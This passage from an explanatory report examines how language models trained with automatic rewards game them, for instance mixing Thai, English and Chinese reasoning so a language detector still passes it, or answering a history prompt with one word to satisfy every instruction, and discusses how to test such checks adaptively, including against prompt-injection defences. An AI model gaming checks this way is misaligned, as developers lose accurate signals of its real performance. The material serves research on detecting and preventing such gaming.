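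DeepSeek tested its rule by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency declined steadily without the rule and stayed stable with it. Mathematics results were about the same either way. Coding results were slightly worse with the rule, which DeepSeek accepted because people prefer reasoning they can read. *Magistral* reports little language mixing and no loss of reasoning performance with its 0.1 bonus, and says that the model could also reason in languages outside the translated set.

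### Mixed reasoning that passes a language detector

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared several rewards on the same five languages. One added 0.1 if a language detector assigned the whole response to the target language, much like Magistral's rule. Another, their reproduction of the M-Thinker method, combined a whole-response rule with a second reward, in which a stronger model judged how well the reasoning matched reasoning in English. Their own method checks each line separately. The table gives averages over the five languages for the 4-billion-parameter model.

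| Reward, besides correctness | Correct answers | Lines in the target language | Correct, with at least 90% of lines in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Whole-response rule | 26.8% | 93.3% | 20.2% |
| Whole-response rule and judge | 35.2% | 86.4% | 23.4% |
| Line-by-line rule | 33.0% | 97.5% | 32.3% |

When correctness was the only other reward, the whole-response rule largely worked, but it reduced accuracy by about 6 points. Giving up a bonus of this size would be worthwhile only if the loss reached 11 points, which may explain why the model kept to the target language.

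Adding the judge raised accuracy but undermined the rule. In a published example, the model correctly solved a Thai problem about terminating decimals, but its reasoning switched between Thai, English and Chinese, often within a sentence. The detector, langdetect, still identified the response as Thai with a probability of 0.9999995. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the model used its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to score well with the judge, and included enough Thai to pass the detector.

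The probability measures the detector's confidence that Thai is the best single label, not the share of the text that is in Thai. Detectors of this kind combine many small pieces of evidence. Suppose 55 pieces favour Thai and 45 favour Chinese, and each makes its language four times as likely relative to the other. The 10 extra pieces for Thai give odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, although the text is nearly half Chinese.

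The line-by-line rule ignores lines that contain only mathematics and calculates the share of the remaining lines in the target language. A correct response earns a reward of 1.1 if this share reaches a threshold and 1.0 otherwise. A wrong answer gains nothing from being in the right language. The threshold starts at 10%. Every 40 training steps, the program checks whether at least 90% of the well-formed correct responses meet the threshold, and if so raises it by 10 percentage points, up to 95%.

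Accuracy was lower at every step in a variant without the gradually rising threshold. That variant gave correct responses a bonus of 0.1 times the share of lines in the target language, which is close to DeepSeek's formula. The share rose faster, but Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model switched language before it had learned to reason well in the new one. The last row of the table therefore reflects the gradual increase as well as the finer check. It also reflects different worked examples at the start of training, in which translations had replaced 30% of the lines of English reasoning.

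A model could get around the line rule by packing its English into one very long line. The longest lines were longer than under the whole-response rule in four of the five languages. In French, for example, they averaged 223 tokens against 184. Wang, Liu and colleagues had a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, check the longest lines for mixed languages, and it found them in only 0.7% to 1.6% of those lines. This is better evidence than another check with langdetect would be, because the training had optimised against langdetect.

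### Short answers that satisfy every instruction

Developers also reward models for following explicit instructions about format and wording, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A program can check these exactly, so it makes few mistakes, but a response can follow every instruction without doing the task.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a public set of prompts with instructions of this type. A response earned a reward of 1 if it met every instruction and 1/256 if it broke any, whatever else it contained. On held-out prompts, the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. By step 390, 38% of responses scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words.

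One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model answered only "China" and received the maximum score. Another prompt asked how many solutions an equation has and required quotation marks nested three deep. The model returned a long series of increasing numbers surrounded by quotation marks.

Short answers score well because each extra sentence is another chance to break a rule. If each sentence has a 2% chance of breaking one, a 20-sentence chapter passes about 67% of the time, while a one-word answer to the history prompt always passes. A reward that gives no credit for the chapter's additional content therefore favours the one-word answer.

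In LIFT-Train, Goldstein and colleagues' alternative, the task is to write a document with a set outline, and each instruction applies to one section. The checker receives only that section, so a French paragraph elsewhere cannot satisfy an instruction to write section 2 in French. A language model judges the many requirements about what a section must cover. With this reward, the median response length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no response under 30 words scored 0.8 or higher.

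The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit. LIFT-Train always asks for a document, whereas IFTrain takes its prompts from real conversations with chatbots, some of which may call for a short reply. But this difference cannot explain why answers to the same IFTrain prompts became so much shorter during training. Goldstein and colleagues also trained on a version of LIFT-Train without sections, in which every instruction applied to the whole response. Answers stayed reasonably long in that version too, so the checks on content, more than the division into sections, seem to have prevented the collapse in length.

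Standard test scores could easily mislead a developer here. Training on IFTrain raised the score on IFBench, a test of similar instructions, by 16 points, while training on LIFT-Train raised it by 0.8. On two broader tests that also assess content, LIFT-Train did slightly better, raising the scores by 0.9 and 0.3 points while IFTrain lowered them by 1.8 and 0.8.

### Why some rules held and others failed

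The failures occurred because the check allowed some bad text and the reward encouraged it. The detector classified the Thai response as a whole, so the model could mix languages within it and keep the bonus. The judge's reward then gave it an incentive to do so. Under the line-by-line rule, the same mixture would have lost the bonus if enough lines were classified as English or Chinese. However, Wang, Liu and colleagues did not combine that rule with the judge's reward, so their results do not show whether a finer check alone would have prevented the mixing under that added incentive.

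A finer check also makes a weakness easier to see. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the whole-response rule and judge produced correct responses with at least 80% of lines in the target language 38.2% of the time, against 37.9% for the line-by-line method. When the requirement was raised to 95% of lines, these figures fell to 22.9% and 34.3%. Testing only at 80% would have made the two methods look equally good.

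In the IFTrain experiment, the reward depended only on following the instructions, so no task reward competed with them. DeepSeek and Mistral instead added their language rules to a reward for correct answers, so a response that satisfied only the language rule received little reward.

Wang, Lee and colleagues met the same problem at NVIDIA, partly with the same training data. Training on a rule-based checker alone lowered scores on a test of how well people would like the answers. They point out that a badly written summary still earns full marks for staying under 300 words. For models that always reason before answering, they changed the reward to

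reward = 1 + sigmoid(z) if the response meets the instructions, and 0 otherwise

where z is the reward model's score in standard deviations from the mean for that prompt. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A response that meets the instructions earns 1.73 if its quality is one standard deviation above the mean, and 1.27 if it is one below. A one-word answer would still pass but would usually lose to a good answer that also passed. If no good answer in the group met the instructions, the one-word answer would still win.

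The two parts of this reward conflict in practice. Before the instruction training, optimising against the reward model alone lowered scores on IFEval, a test of strict instruction following, by 12 to 21 points, depending on the model. The 14-billion-parameter model's IFEval score then rose from 56.2 to 81.9 by the end of all training, while its answer-quality score fell from 93.1 to 89.5. Later training on mathematics and code may account for some of the decline in answer quality.

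Judging content is also less reliable than counting words. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 305 examples, of which the annotators rejected 78. The judge accepted 45 of those 78 when it was given only the relevant section, and 68 when it was given the whole response. Checking a smaller unit therefore helps a judge as well as a language detector, but this judge still passed more than half of the failures, and a model trained for longer might learn to exploit that.

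### The case for rules

Despite these failures, a simple rule has practical advantages over a learned judge. It costs very little to run. Wang, Liu and colleagues note that waiting for M-Thinker's judge slowed training and could leave hardware idle, whereas their language detection is lightweight. A rule is also open to inspection. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measure Greek reasoning as

g = Greek letters / (Greek letters + Latin letters)

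after removing code and mathematical notation. Anyone can recompute this from a saved response and see exactly which letters lowered the score.

Such a rule also gives the same text the same score throughout training, and developers don't need to retrain it. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen large-scale training exploit them and retraining them takes a lot of computation. It used them for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

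The Greek experiments show that simple measures can be useful when other evidence is noisy. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one training run with three random seeds, accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 76.4%, a larger spread than any effect of data or method they had measured. The Greek share was 1.00 in all three runs. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards also reduced two formatting faults. The share of answers missing the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5%, and the share in which the answer leaked into the reasoning fell from 3.5% to zero. Neither improved in a control run with random rewards.

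But a fixed rule keeps any gaps it starts with. Kirouane and Petrocheilos recognise that a response can have 95% Greek letters and still contain a whole paragraph of English. To find such switches, they labelled sentences by hand in about 150 pieces of reasoning for each condition. A length limit can also be unintentionally stricter for one language than another. Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in the models they used, so the same token limit allows less than half as many words of reasoning in Greek. A word limit would be more equal.

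## When natural text still exploits the proxy

Constraints on naturalness work best when exploiting the proxy makes the text look strange, but text that exploits the proxy often looks normal. For example, a machine translation system can sample a hundred mostly fluent translations of a sentence from a competent reference model and keep the one that an automatic quality metric rates highest. Because that translation is an ordinary sample from the reference model, it will usually pass any check on its grammar, language or perplexity, even if it gives the wrong date.

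A limit on KL divergence would hardly help either, because keeping one of 100 samples, as with best-of-n, adds at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Most translation metrics compare a translation with one written by a person, but a new sentence has no such reference. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* (MBR) gets around this by using the model's own samples as references:

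1. The translation model writes a set of samples, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. The program takes one sample as the candidate. The metric scores it against each sample in turn, as if that sample were the human reference.
3. The program averages these scores, then does the same for every other candidate.
4. It keeps the candidate with the highest average.

With N samples h₁ to hₙ and a metric u, the score of candidate hᵢ is

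(1/N) Σⱼ u(hᵢ, hⱼ)

A candidate with a high average score resembles most of the texts the model might have generated. This makes a serious error less likely, if the metric penalises serious errors.

Suppose a German notice says "Die Brücke wird vom 3. bis 14. März gesperrt", and the model writes three candidate translations. The table gives the similarity between each pair according to an invented metric. It leaves out each candidate's comparison with itself, which would add the same amount to every total.

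| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The bridge is being closed from 3 to 14 March. | – | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.795 |
| B: From 3 to 14 March the bridge will be blocked. | 0.74 | – | 0.79 | 0.765 |
| C: The bridge will be closed from 3 to 24 March. | 0.85 | 0.79 | – | 0.820 |

C wins because its wording is closest to that of the other two, and the metric deducts only 0.03 from each comparison for the wrong date. If the deduction were 0.20, C's average would fall to 0.65 and A would win with 0.71. Two of the three samples have the right date, so they contained enough information to avoid the error, but the metric gave the date too little weight.

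MBR can improve translations considerably. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022), professional translators rated translations that MBR had selected with BLEURT, a neural metric, significantly higher than translations from beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable text under the model. The MBR translations were less probable, so a developer who tried to prevent metric errors by requiring more probable text would lose some of this improvement.

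### Wrong numbers and names

COMET is a neural metric that predicts how people would rate a translation, given the source sentence and a reference. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used MBR to look for errors that COMET overlooks. They translated about 2,000 sentences between English and German, sampling 100 translations of each, and compared the ones that different metrics selected. In one German sentence, a musician left his band in 1970, but the translation selected with COMET gave the year as 1980. Another translation changed the Algerian president's name from "Tebboune" to "Tebboene".

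To see how common this was, they checked the numbers in every selected translation against the source and reviewed the apparent errors by hand. About 4.4% of numbers were wrong when translations were selected with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, two older metrics that count shared words or characters. The error rate was 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version, even though the newer version was trained on more detailed human ratings. The metric must account for the difference, because all four were used to select from the same samples, and most of the samples had the right numbers in the cases that first drew attention to the problem.

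Amrhein and Sennrich then altered human translations in one place at a time and measured the drop in the 2020 version's MBR score. For translations into English, changing one digit of a number lowered the score by 0.024 on average, while changing one letter of an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270. Two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average. A candidate with a wrong digit can therefore outscore a correct one if its wording is only slightly better.

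Even with human translations as references, changing a digit lowered the score by only a tenth as much as changing a letter in a noun (0.041 against 0.410). The result is therefore not due only to samples being poor references.

An earlier test had suggested that COMET handled numbers well, because it usually scored a correct human translation above a copy with swapped numbers. Both findings can be true. When two texts differ only in a number, even a tiny deduction is enough to rank the correct one higher. But a search chooses among candidates that differ in many ways at once, and those other differences can easily outweigh a small deduction. A developer who tests a metric only on isolated errors can easily miss this problem.

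To make COMET more sensitive to such errors, Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with altered numbers or names to its roughly 640,000 original training examples and gave the altered ones lower ratings. The largest rating reduction they tried made COMET more sensitive to several types of error, but still not sensitive enough to a substituted digit. Selecting translations with the retrained metric got more numbers and names right than before, but it never beat the better of the two older metrics. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers in nearly the same way, which may be hard to undo with later training.

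None of the three causes of reward gaming fully explains this weakness. Covariate shift contributes, because COMET learned mainly from beam-search translations, which contain fewer such errors than random samples do. Human raters may also have let some wrong numbers pass, which would be a labelling error. But if the metric barely distinguishes 1970 from 1980, correct labels on familiar text will not fully solve the problem.

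A direct rule that discards any candidate whose numbers differ from those in the source could help more. The script that Amrhein and Sennrich used to find errors made this comparison and wrongly flagged about 3% of numbers, for instance where "3 pm" had become "15:00". With 100 candidates, losing a few good ones hardly matters. The rule works because it compares the translation with its source, which a plausibility test does not do. However, someone has to discover a weakness before writing a rule for it. Amrhein and Sennrich also noticed reversed meanings and nonsensical German compounds, but did not count them.

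### Judging with a second metric

A metric's scores are not a fair measure of translations it was used to select, because selection favours the translations that the metric overrates. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared automatic scores with human ratings and found that scoring with a different metric does not solve this problem. Neural metrics overrated the translations selected by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, even when the selection had used a different neural metric.

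The likely reason is that the metrics share errors. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 among the candidates, and a metric adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of 100 candidates will then score about 3.5 points above average on that metric, with quality and error each contributing about 1.77. If a second metric's errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's, it repeats 60% of the error, and the winner scores about 2.84 points above average on it. This is closer to the winner's true quality than 3.5, but still more than a point too high.

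If an experiment uses one model as the proxy and another as the trusted judge, and both learned from similar data, part of the measured improvement may come from errors they share.

### Averaging several proxies

Averaging several proxies partly cancels out the errors they do not share. In human evaluations by Kovacs and colleagues, MBR with an ensemble of metrics gave better translations than MBR with a single metric.

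The benefit depends on how different the errors are. In the example, a perfect metric would select a translation about 2.5 points above average in quality. The table shows the results for imperfect metrics.

| Metrics used for selection | Quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| One | 1.77 |
| Average of five, errors correlated at 0.6 | 1.93 |
| Average of unlimited number, errors correlated at 0.6 | 1.98 |
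| Average of five, independent errors | 2.29 |

Five metrics with independent errors do better than any number of similar ones. An ensemble should therefore combine proxies that differ in training data and method. An old metric that counts matching characters may be worth including because it is sensitive to numbers.

The same reasoning applies to reward models. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on their own reward model and on several alternatives, then had GPT-4 compare the answers. Their results give indirect evidence about ensembles. With Qwen2.5-7B as the chatbot, their method won 71.1% of comparisons on helpfulness questions against a single standard reward model and lost 13.4%. Against an ensemble that averaged several reward models, it won 34.8% and lost 22.0%. On these questions, the ensemble did better against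 their method than the single model did for all four chatbots, although the difference was small for Llama3-8B.

Averaging over an ensemble helps with covariate shift, since models that weren't trained on a kind of text often score it differently. It can also weaken noise-induced correlations if each model is trained on labels from different annotators, whose mistakes are unlikely to follow the same pattern. It helps little with naturally occurring correlations, because if good translations in every dataset tend to contain ellipses, every model can learn to reward ellipses.

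### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar text

Another fix is to lower the proxy's score where the proxy is likely to be unreliable. The pessimistic imitator described earlier applies the same principle to the reference model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026) applies it to the reward model in best-of-n sampling.

The method uses a second, smaller network. As the reward model reads a response, one of its intermediate layers produces a set of numbers, written T(x) for a response x. The second network learns to predict these numbers from typical responses, and its prediction is P(x). On unusual responses the predictions tend to be poor, so the size of the error indicates how unfamiliar a response is. The new score is

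r(x) − λ‖P(x) − T(x)‖²

where r(x) is the original reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take the three summaries of the Mill Lane notice, and suppose that the squared error is 5.0 for the gibberish and 0.2 for each of the other two. With λ = 1, the gibberish falls from 6.4 to 1.4, below the accurate summary at 1.9. The false summary still wins with 2.8.

In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The second network learned only from the model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The tests also included MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell of the table gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy with 512.

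| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination was best and lost little accuracy with more samples. The paper says its accuracy rose steadily, but the table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the other two tests, the program did better when it ignored the reward and chose the most familiar answer. The reward model must have been harmful there, since the penalty contains no direct information about whether an answer is correct. A developer would need trusted answers to tell which case applied and set λ accordingly.

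The penalty seems to respond partly to format. The wordy wrong answer mentioned at the start, which the reward model scored highly, also left out the marker that should precede the final number. The penalty moved it from 1st to 996th of 1,000 answers, and the paper suggests that this was probably because of the missing marker. A wrong answer in the right format might therefore have escaped the penalty.

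The second network's target and size also matter. When it had to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's own layer, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 samples was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the main method at the same penalty strength. Larger networks predicted the layer more accurately but led to slightly worse selections. The paper attributes this to their accuracy even on unusual responses, which meant that prediction error could no longer be used to identify those responses.

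This repair only partly addresses covariate shift, because the second network learns from the language model's own answers as a substitute for the reward model's training data. If the language model often writes a kind of answer that the reward model has never seen, that answer will still count as familiar. Both kinds of spurious correlation remain, because they affect typical text and the penalty on typical text is small.

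### Reward models that discard information

Miao and colleagues try to stop the reward model from learning irrelevant features in the first place. Their model first compresses each response into a short list of numbers with some random noise, and then calculates the reward from those numbers alone. Training balances two aims. The numbers should predict which of two responses people preferred, but they should carry as little other information about the text as possible. This design is an *information bottleneck*. The objective for each pair of responses is

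ln(probability given to the preferred response) − β × (information cost)

where the cost is the KL divergence of each response's noisy numbers from a fixed normal distribution, added over the two responses. Here β is the weight on compression, unrelated to the penalty on the chatbot.

A feature survives training only if it improves the average log probability by more than the penalty for encoding it. Suppose that encoding a feature, such as a closing piece of advice, adds a penalty of 0.05 per pair after multiplying by β. If the response with the feature is preferred in 60% of pairs, using the feature improves the average log probability by only 0.02, and training drops it. If that response is preferred in 90% of pairs, the improvement is 0.37, and training keeps the feature. The bottleneck has the same effect whether the advice makes a response better or merely tends to accompany better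 responses.

It should therefore remove weak spurious correlations and keep strong ones. Correlations caused by noise may also survive if they involve a rare feature, because encoding a rare feature adds little to the average penalty, even though it also improves the average prediction very little.

Miao and colleagues also used the compressed numbers to measure how far responses lay from those the chatbot had given before reinforcement learning. Responses that GPT-4 identified as showing signs of reward hacking lay far from them. The researchers saw no such separation inside a standard reward model. They used *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how much each number normally varies. A shift of 0.5 is unremarkable in a number with a standard deviation of 1 but very large in one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

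They added a penalty proportional to this distance during training. This resembles a KL penalty but lets the chatbot change its wording freely as long as the compressed numbers stay in the usual range. They also propose that developers track, as a warning signal, the share of responses so distant that fewer than 1% of the original ones would be expected to lie as far out. If that share climbs during training, the developer can stop early without collecting new human ratings.

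The bottleneck made the reward model better, but it was not always enough on its own. On a set of safety questions, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the bottleneck alone won 31.5% of comparisons and lost 35.5% against the same model trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty. Adding the distance penalty, which keeps the model near its earlier behaviour, raised wins to 35.5% and cut losses to 20.6%.

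GPT-4 both identified the hacked responses and judged the final answers, so the evidence depends heavily on one model's judgement. If GPT-4 missed a fluent kind of hacking, it could have labelled those responses as normal and then preferred them when judging the final answers. The distance penalty also shares a limitation with the penalty in *From Curiosity to Caution*. It acts against covariate shift, so a false summary that closely resembles ordinary summaries will receive only a small penalty.

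### More preference data

These repairs all work around a reward model's errors. A developer can also try to reduce those errors by collecting more human comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that more data delays overoptimisation, but gave no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026).

Their theory treats the choice of a response as choosing from a list of items with unknown values:

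1. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt.
2. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses, so on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt.
3. The data reveal nothing about any other response. At best, the program can pick the highest of about 2pM values, and the highest of m normal values is on average no more than σ√(2 ln m) above the mean.
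4. A divergence budget of K nats separately limits the gain to σ√(2K).

Together these give

gain ≤ σ√(2 min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

Suppose M is 300,000 and p is 1%. The logarithm is then 8.7, so the gain is at most 4.2 standard deviations, and a divergence budget above 8.7 nats cannot raise this limit. Annotating ten times as many comparisons raises the limit by about 12%, to 4.7 standard deviations, and raises the useful budget to 11 nats.

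To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its labels for between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses. For each small model, they found the number of samples, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest true reward on new prompts. They then examined how this number grew with the number of labelled pairs.

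For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, ln M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained only 57.1%. The statistical test did not distinguish between the first two for that model, but it favoured the square root for the two larger ones. With either formula, increasing M brings sharply diminishing returns. The result held approximately when the researchers randomly reversed about a third of the labels.

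That last finding concerns errors unrelated to the text's content. Collecting more comparisons helps against these random errors because they average out. Noise-induced spurious correlations come from errors that share a pattern, and the correlations persist if annotators keep making those errors. In the Sudoku experiment by Pang and colleagues, ten times as many grids with the same labelling fault would have included 5,000 mislabelled grids ending in 7 instead of 500. Naturally occurring correlations also persist, because new text of the same kind contains them.

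More data helps most clearly with covariate shift, if the new comparisons cover kinds of text that were missing before. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, extra comparisons always came with new prompts, so the reward model trained on more subjects as well as more labels. More comparisons on the same prompts might have helped less.

The theory also assumes that the labels reflect the true objective apart from random error. The 70-billion-parameter model's scores meet this assumption by definition, because the experiment treats them as the truth. The assumption fails when human annotators approve confident summaries without checking the source. Training on more of their labels would make a reward model better at predicting their approval, including their approval of the false summary of the Mill Lane notice.

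## Testing constraints before relying on them

Several of the constraints described so far did well in a first test and badly in a later one that was closer to a real search. A developer can find most such weaknesses in advance with four tests: measure how often the constraint wrongly passes bad text, vary one part of the system at a time, let the search take the constraint into account, and follow a trusted measure of quality as the search gets stronger. The later tests take more work, so it makes sense to run them in this order.

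### How many bad texts get through

Suppose a check wrongly passes 1 bad text in 1,000. A developer who tries it on 100 random bad texts will see no mistakes about 90% of the time. If a search then tries 10,000 independent bad texts, about 10 will pass, and the chance that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 20,000. The check's error rate is the same in both cases, but the search makes 100 times as many attempts and needs only one to pass.

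Small tests therefore give little assurance. If 300 trials produce no failures, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would let through 100 of the 10,000 texts. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The texts in a real search are rarely independent. If the 10,000 candidates are variations on 20 strings, and the check treats all variations of a string alike, the chance that any candidate passes is only about 2%. But if one string passes, all 500 of its variations pass too, and the search can choose the one with the highest proxy score. A search also moves towards high-scoring text, where the check may be wrong more often than on random text. The test set should therefore include bad texts that a search has produced.

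A second check helps only if it catches bad texts that the first one misses. Two independent checks that each pass 1 bad text in 1,000 would together pass 1 in a million. But if half the bad texts that pass the first check also pass the second, they together pass 1 in 2,000.

Checks on individual edits have more chances to fail. If a word-swapping search tries 270 unsuitable words, and the check has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each one, there is a 93% chance that it accepts at least one. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes a similar problem with learned checks on unfinished text, where seemingly harmless errors build up during generation and can ruin the result.

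The share of accepted texts that are bad also depends on how often the model writes good ones. For a program that keeps drawing until a text passes, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the share of accepted texts that are good as

Tπ / [Tπ + F(1 − π)]

where π is the share of all drafts that are good, T is the share of good drafts that pass and F is the share of bad drafts that pass. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.001, the result is 99.6% if one draft in five is good. If only one draft in 1,000 is good, it is 47%, so most accepted texts are bad even though the check is the same.

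More attempts cannot improve the share of passing outputs that are actually correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write programs until one passed a small set of tests, then ran a much larger set on the programs that passed. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set but failed the second. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same pattern on three sets of programming problems, and recommends measuring a check's errors before deciding how much to rely on it. The developer should measure these errors separately for each model, since a check that is adequate for a strong model may not be for a weak one.

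*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a check can be less reliable on difficult prompts. Qwen3-8B answered each mathematics problem up to eight times, and the check accepted any response whose final answer matched the correct one. Three mathematicians then judged 100 accepted responses from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group each came from. They rejected 28% when the first two attempts had included both an accepted and a rejected response, 35% when the first accepted response came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth. Some of the rejected responses reached the right number by unsound reasoning. With 100 responses per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is unlikely to be. Two language models that judged larger samples rejected only 24% and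 13% in the last group, so a developer who relied on them instead of people would have greatly underestimated the problem.

A system in use may also receive far more prompts than any test contains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each test prompt's probability of producing a bad output, which gives more information than a single pass or fail. They find that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the highest probability is 1 in 10,000 among 100 prompts and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000 prompts, the forecast is about 0.6% among 10,000 prompts and 2% among 100,000. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability of harmful output among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes later prompts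 come from the same source as the test prompts, so its forecasts do not account for a search that adapts.

### Changing one thing at a time

An attack's success rate depends on both its search method and its constraints. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the older genetic attack, but it also applied looser constraints, so a better search method might not explain the difference. Morris and colleagues separated the two effects by running both search methods under each of two sets of constraints, on 1,000 film-review sentences from the MR dataset.

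| | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Success under strict rules | 10.6% | 12.0% |
| Success under TextFooler's original, looser rules | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Queries per text, strict rules | 27 | 4,432 |
| Queries per text, looser rules | 77 | 3,226 |

The genetic search did slightly better under both sets of rules, so the apparent advance came from the looser rules. Changing the rules shifted the success rate by more than 80 points, compared with at most 4 points for changing the search. The 1.4-point difference between the searches under the strict rules is small enough to be due to chance. Under those rules, using about 160 times as many queries barely raised the success rate, which suggests that the rules limited success more than the amount of search did.

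Morris and colleagues also removed the strict rules one at a time and ran TextFooler's search again. On MR, its success rate rose from 10.6% to 52.9% without the word-embedding rule, 28.7% without the sentence encoder and 11.6% without the grammar checker. The three rules ranked in the same order on the other four datasets.

These figures show how many attacks each rule blocked, but not whether the blocked texts were bad. The grammar checker might have had little effect because the other rules already excluded most errors or because it misses them. In the earlier test with corrupted verbs, it reported fewer than one error for every four introduced, which supports the second explanation. To check, a developer can read a sample of the texts that only the grammar checker rejected, and then a sample of the texts it accepted.

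Removing rules one at a time can also make overlapping rules look less important than they are. The three removals raised success by 61 points in total, whereas the looser rules raised it by 80, even though they kept weaker versions of the word and sentence thresholds. Some attacks must therefore have broken more than one strict rule, so removing just one of those rules would not have let them through. A developer who drops two rules because each seems unnecessary on its own may find that one of them was still needed.

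Another experiment by Morris and colleagues was less well controlled. They added 7,382 examples from TextFooler to a classifier's training data and, in a separate run, 825 from the stricter version. The larger set lowered the classifier's accuracy on real reviews, and the smaller one raised it slightly. Since the sets differed in both size and quality, the result does not show which mattered. Using 825 examples from each would have removed the difference in size.

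The same principle applies to a check's strictness. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), which studies programs written by language models, separates generating candidates from checking them and varies the check's strength. The weakest check accepts everything, three artificial ones reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of incorrect programs, and the rest use real tests. If results are poor even with the strongest check, the model is not producing enough good candidates. If they are poor only with weak checks, selection is the problem. The strongest check also decides which programs count as correct, so its results show the best that selection could achieve, not what a practical check would achieve.

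### Letting the search take the constraint into account

In an *adaptive test*, the search takes the constraint into account. Suppose the 10,000 bad texts all have high proxy scores and the check passes 10 of them. A search that ignores the check picks the text with the highest proxy score, and the developer then applies the check. If the check's mistakes are unrelated to the score, that text has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, so the protection appears almost perfect. An adaptive search applies the check to every candidate and returns the highest scorer among the 10 that pass, so it always finds a bad text that gets past the check.

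The unprepared test applies the check to a single text, which came from a search that did not include the check. But the check protects only if no high-scoring bad text can pass it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) criticise evaluations that use a fixed set of attacks or weak search methods not designed for the defence being tested. They argue that the tester should adapt the search to the defence and spend considerable resources on it. Even an adapted search can miss a weakness if it makes too few attempts. The perplexity filter that Kim and colleagues tested went from perfect to nearly useless on two of three models once the search took the filter into account. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller average gap across several defences of one small model, with the strongest attack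 succeeding 21.7% of the time when fixed and 41.8% when adapted.

The argument applies even if nobody is attacking the system. When a check is part of the reward in reinforcement learning, ordinary training optimises against it, as happened with the language detector that accepted mixed Thai, English and Chinese. If a program runs a check only on the finished text, but discards each failure and repeats the whole search until something passes, it also optimises against the check.

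For a constraint on text, an adaptive test can proceed as follows:

1. Give the search the check's score as well as its verdict. If a string has a perplexity of 2,980 and the limit is 100, almost every small change still fails, so the verdict alone gives no sign of which changes helped. A penalty for the amount above the limit does.
2. Start some runs from natural texts that already pass. Raise the proxy score step by step and reject any change that breaks the constraint.
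3. Allow at least as many candidates as the real system will use, and report the number.
4. Have people or an unused measure judge the winners, because a text that passes with a high proxy score may simply be good.
5. Run the unprepared search as well. The adapted search has a harder task and may get stuck, so its failure does not prove that simpler methods would fail.

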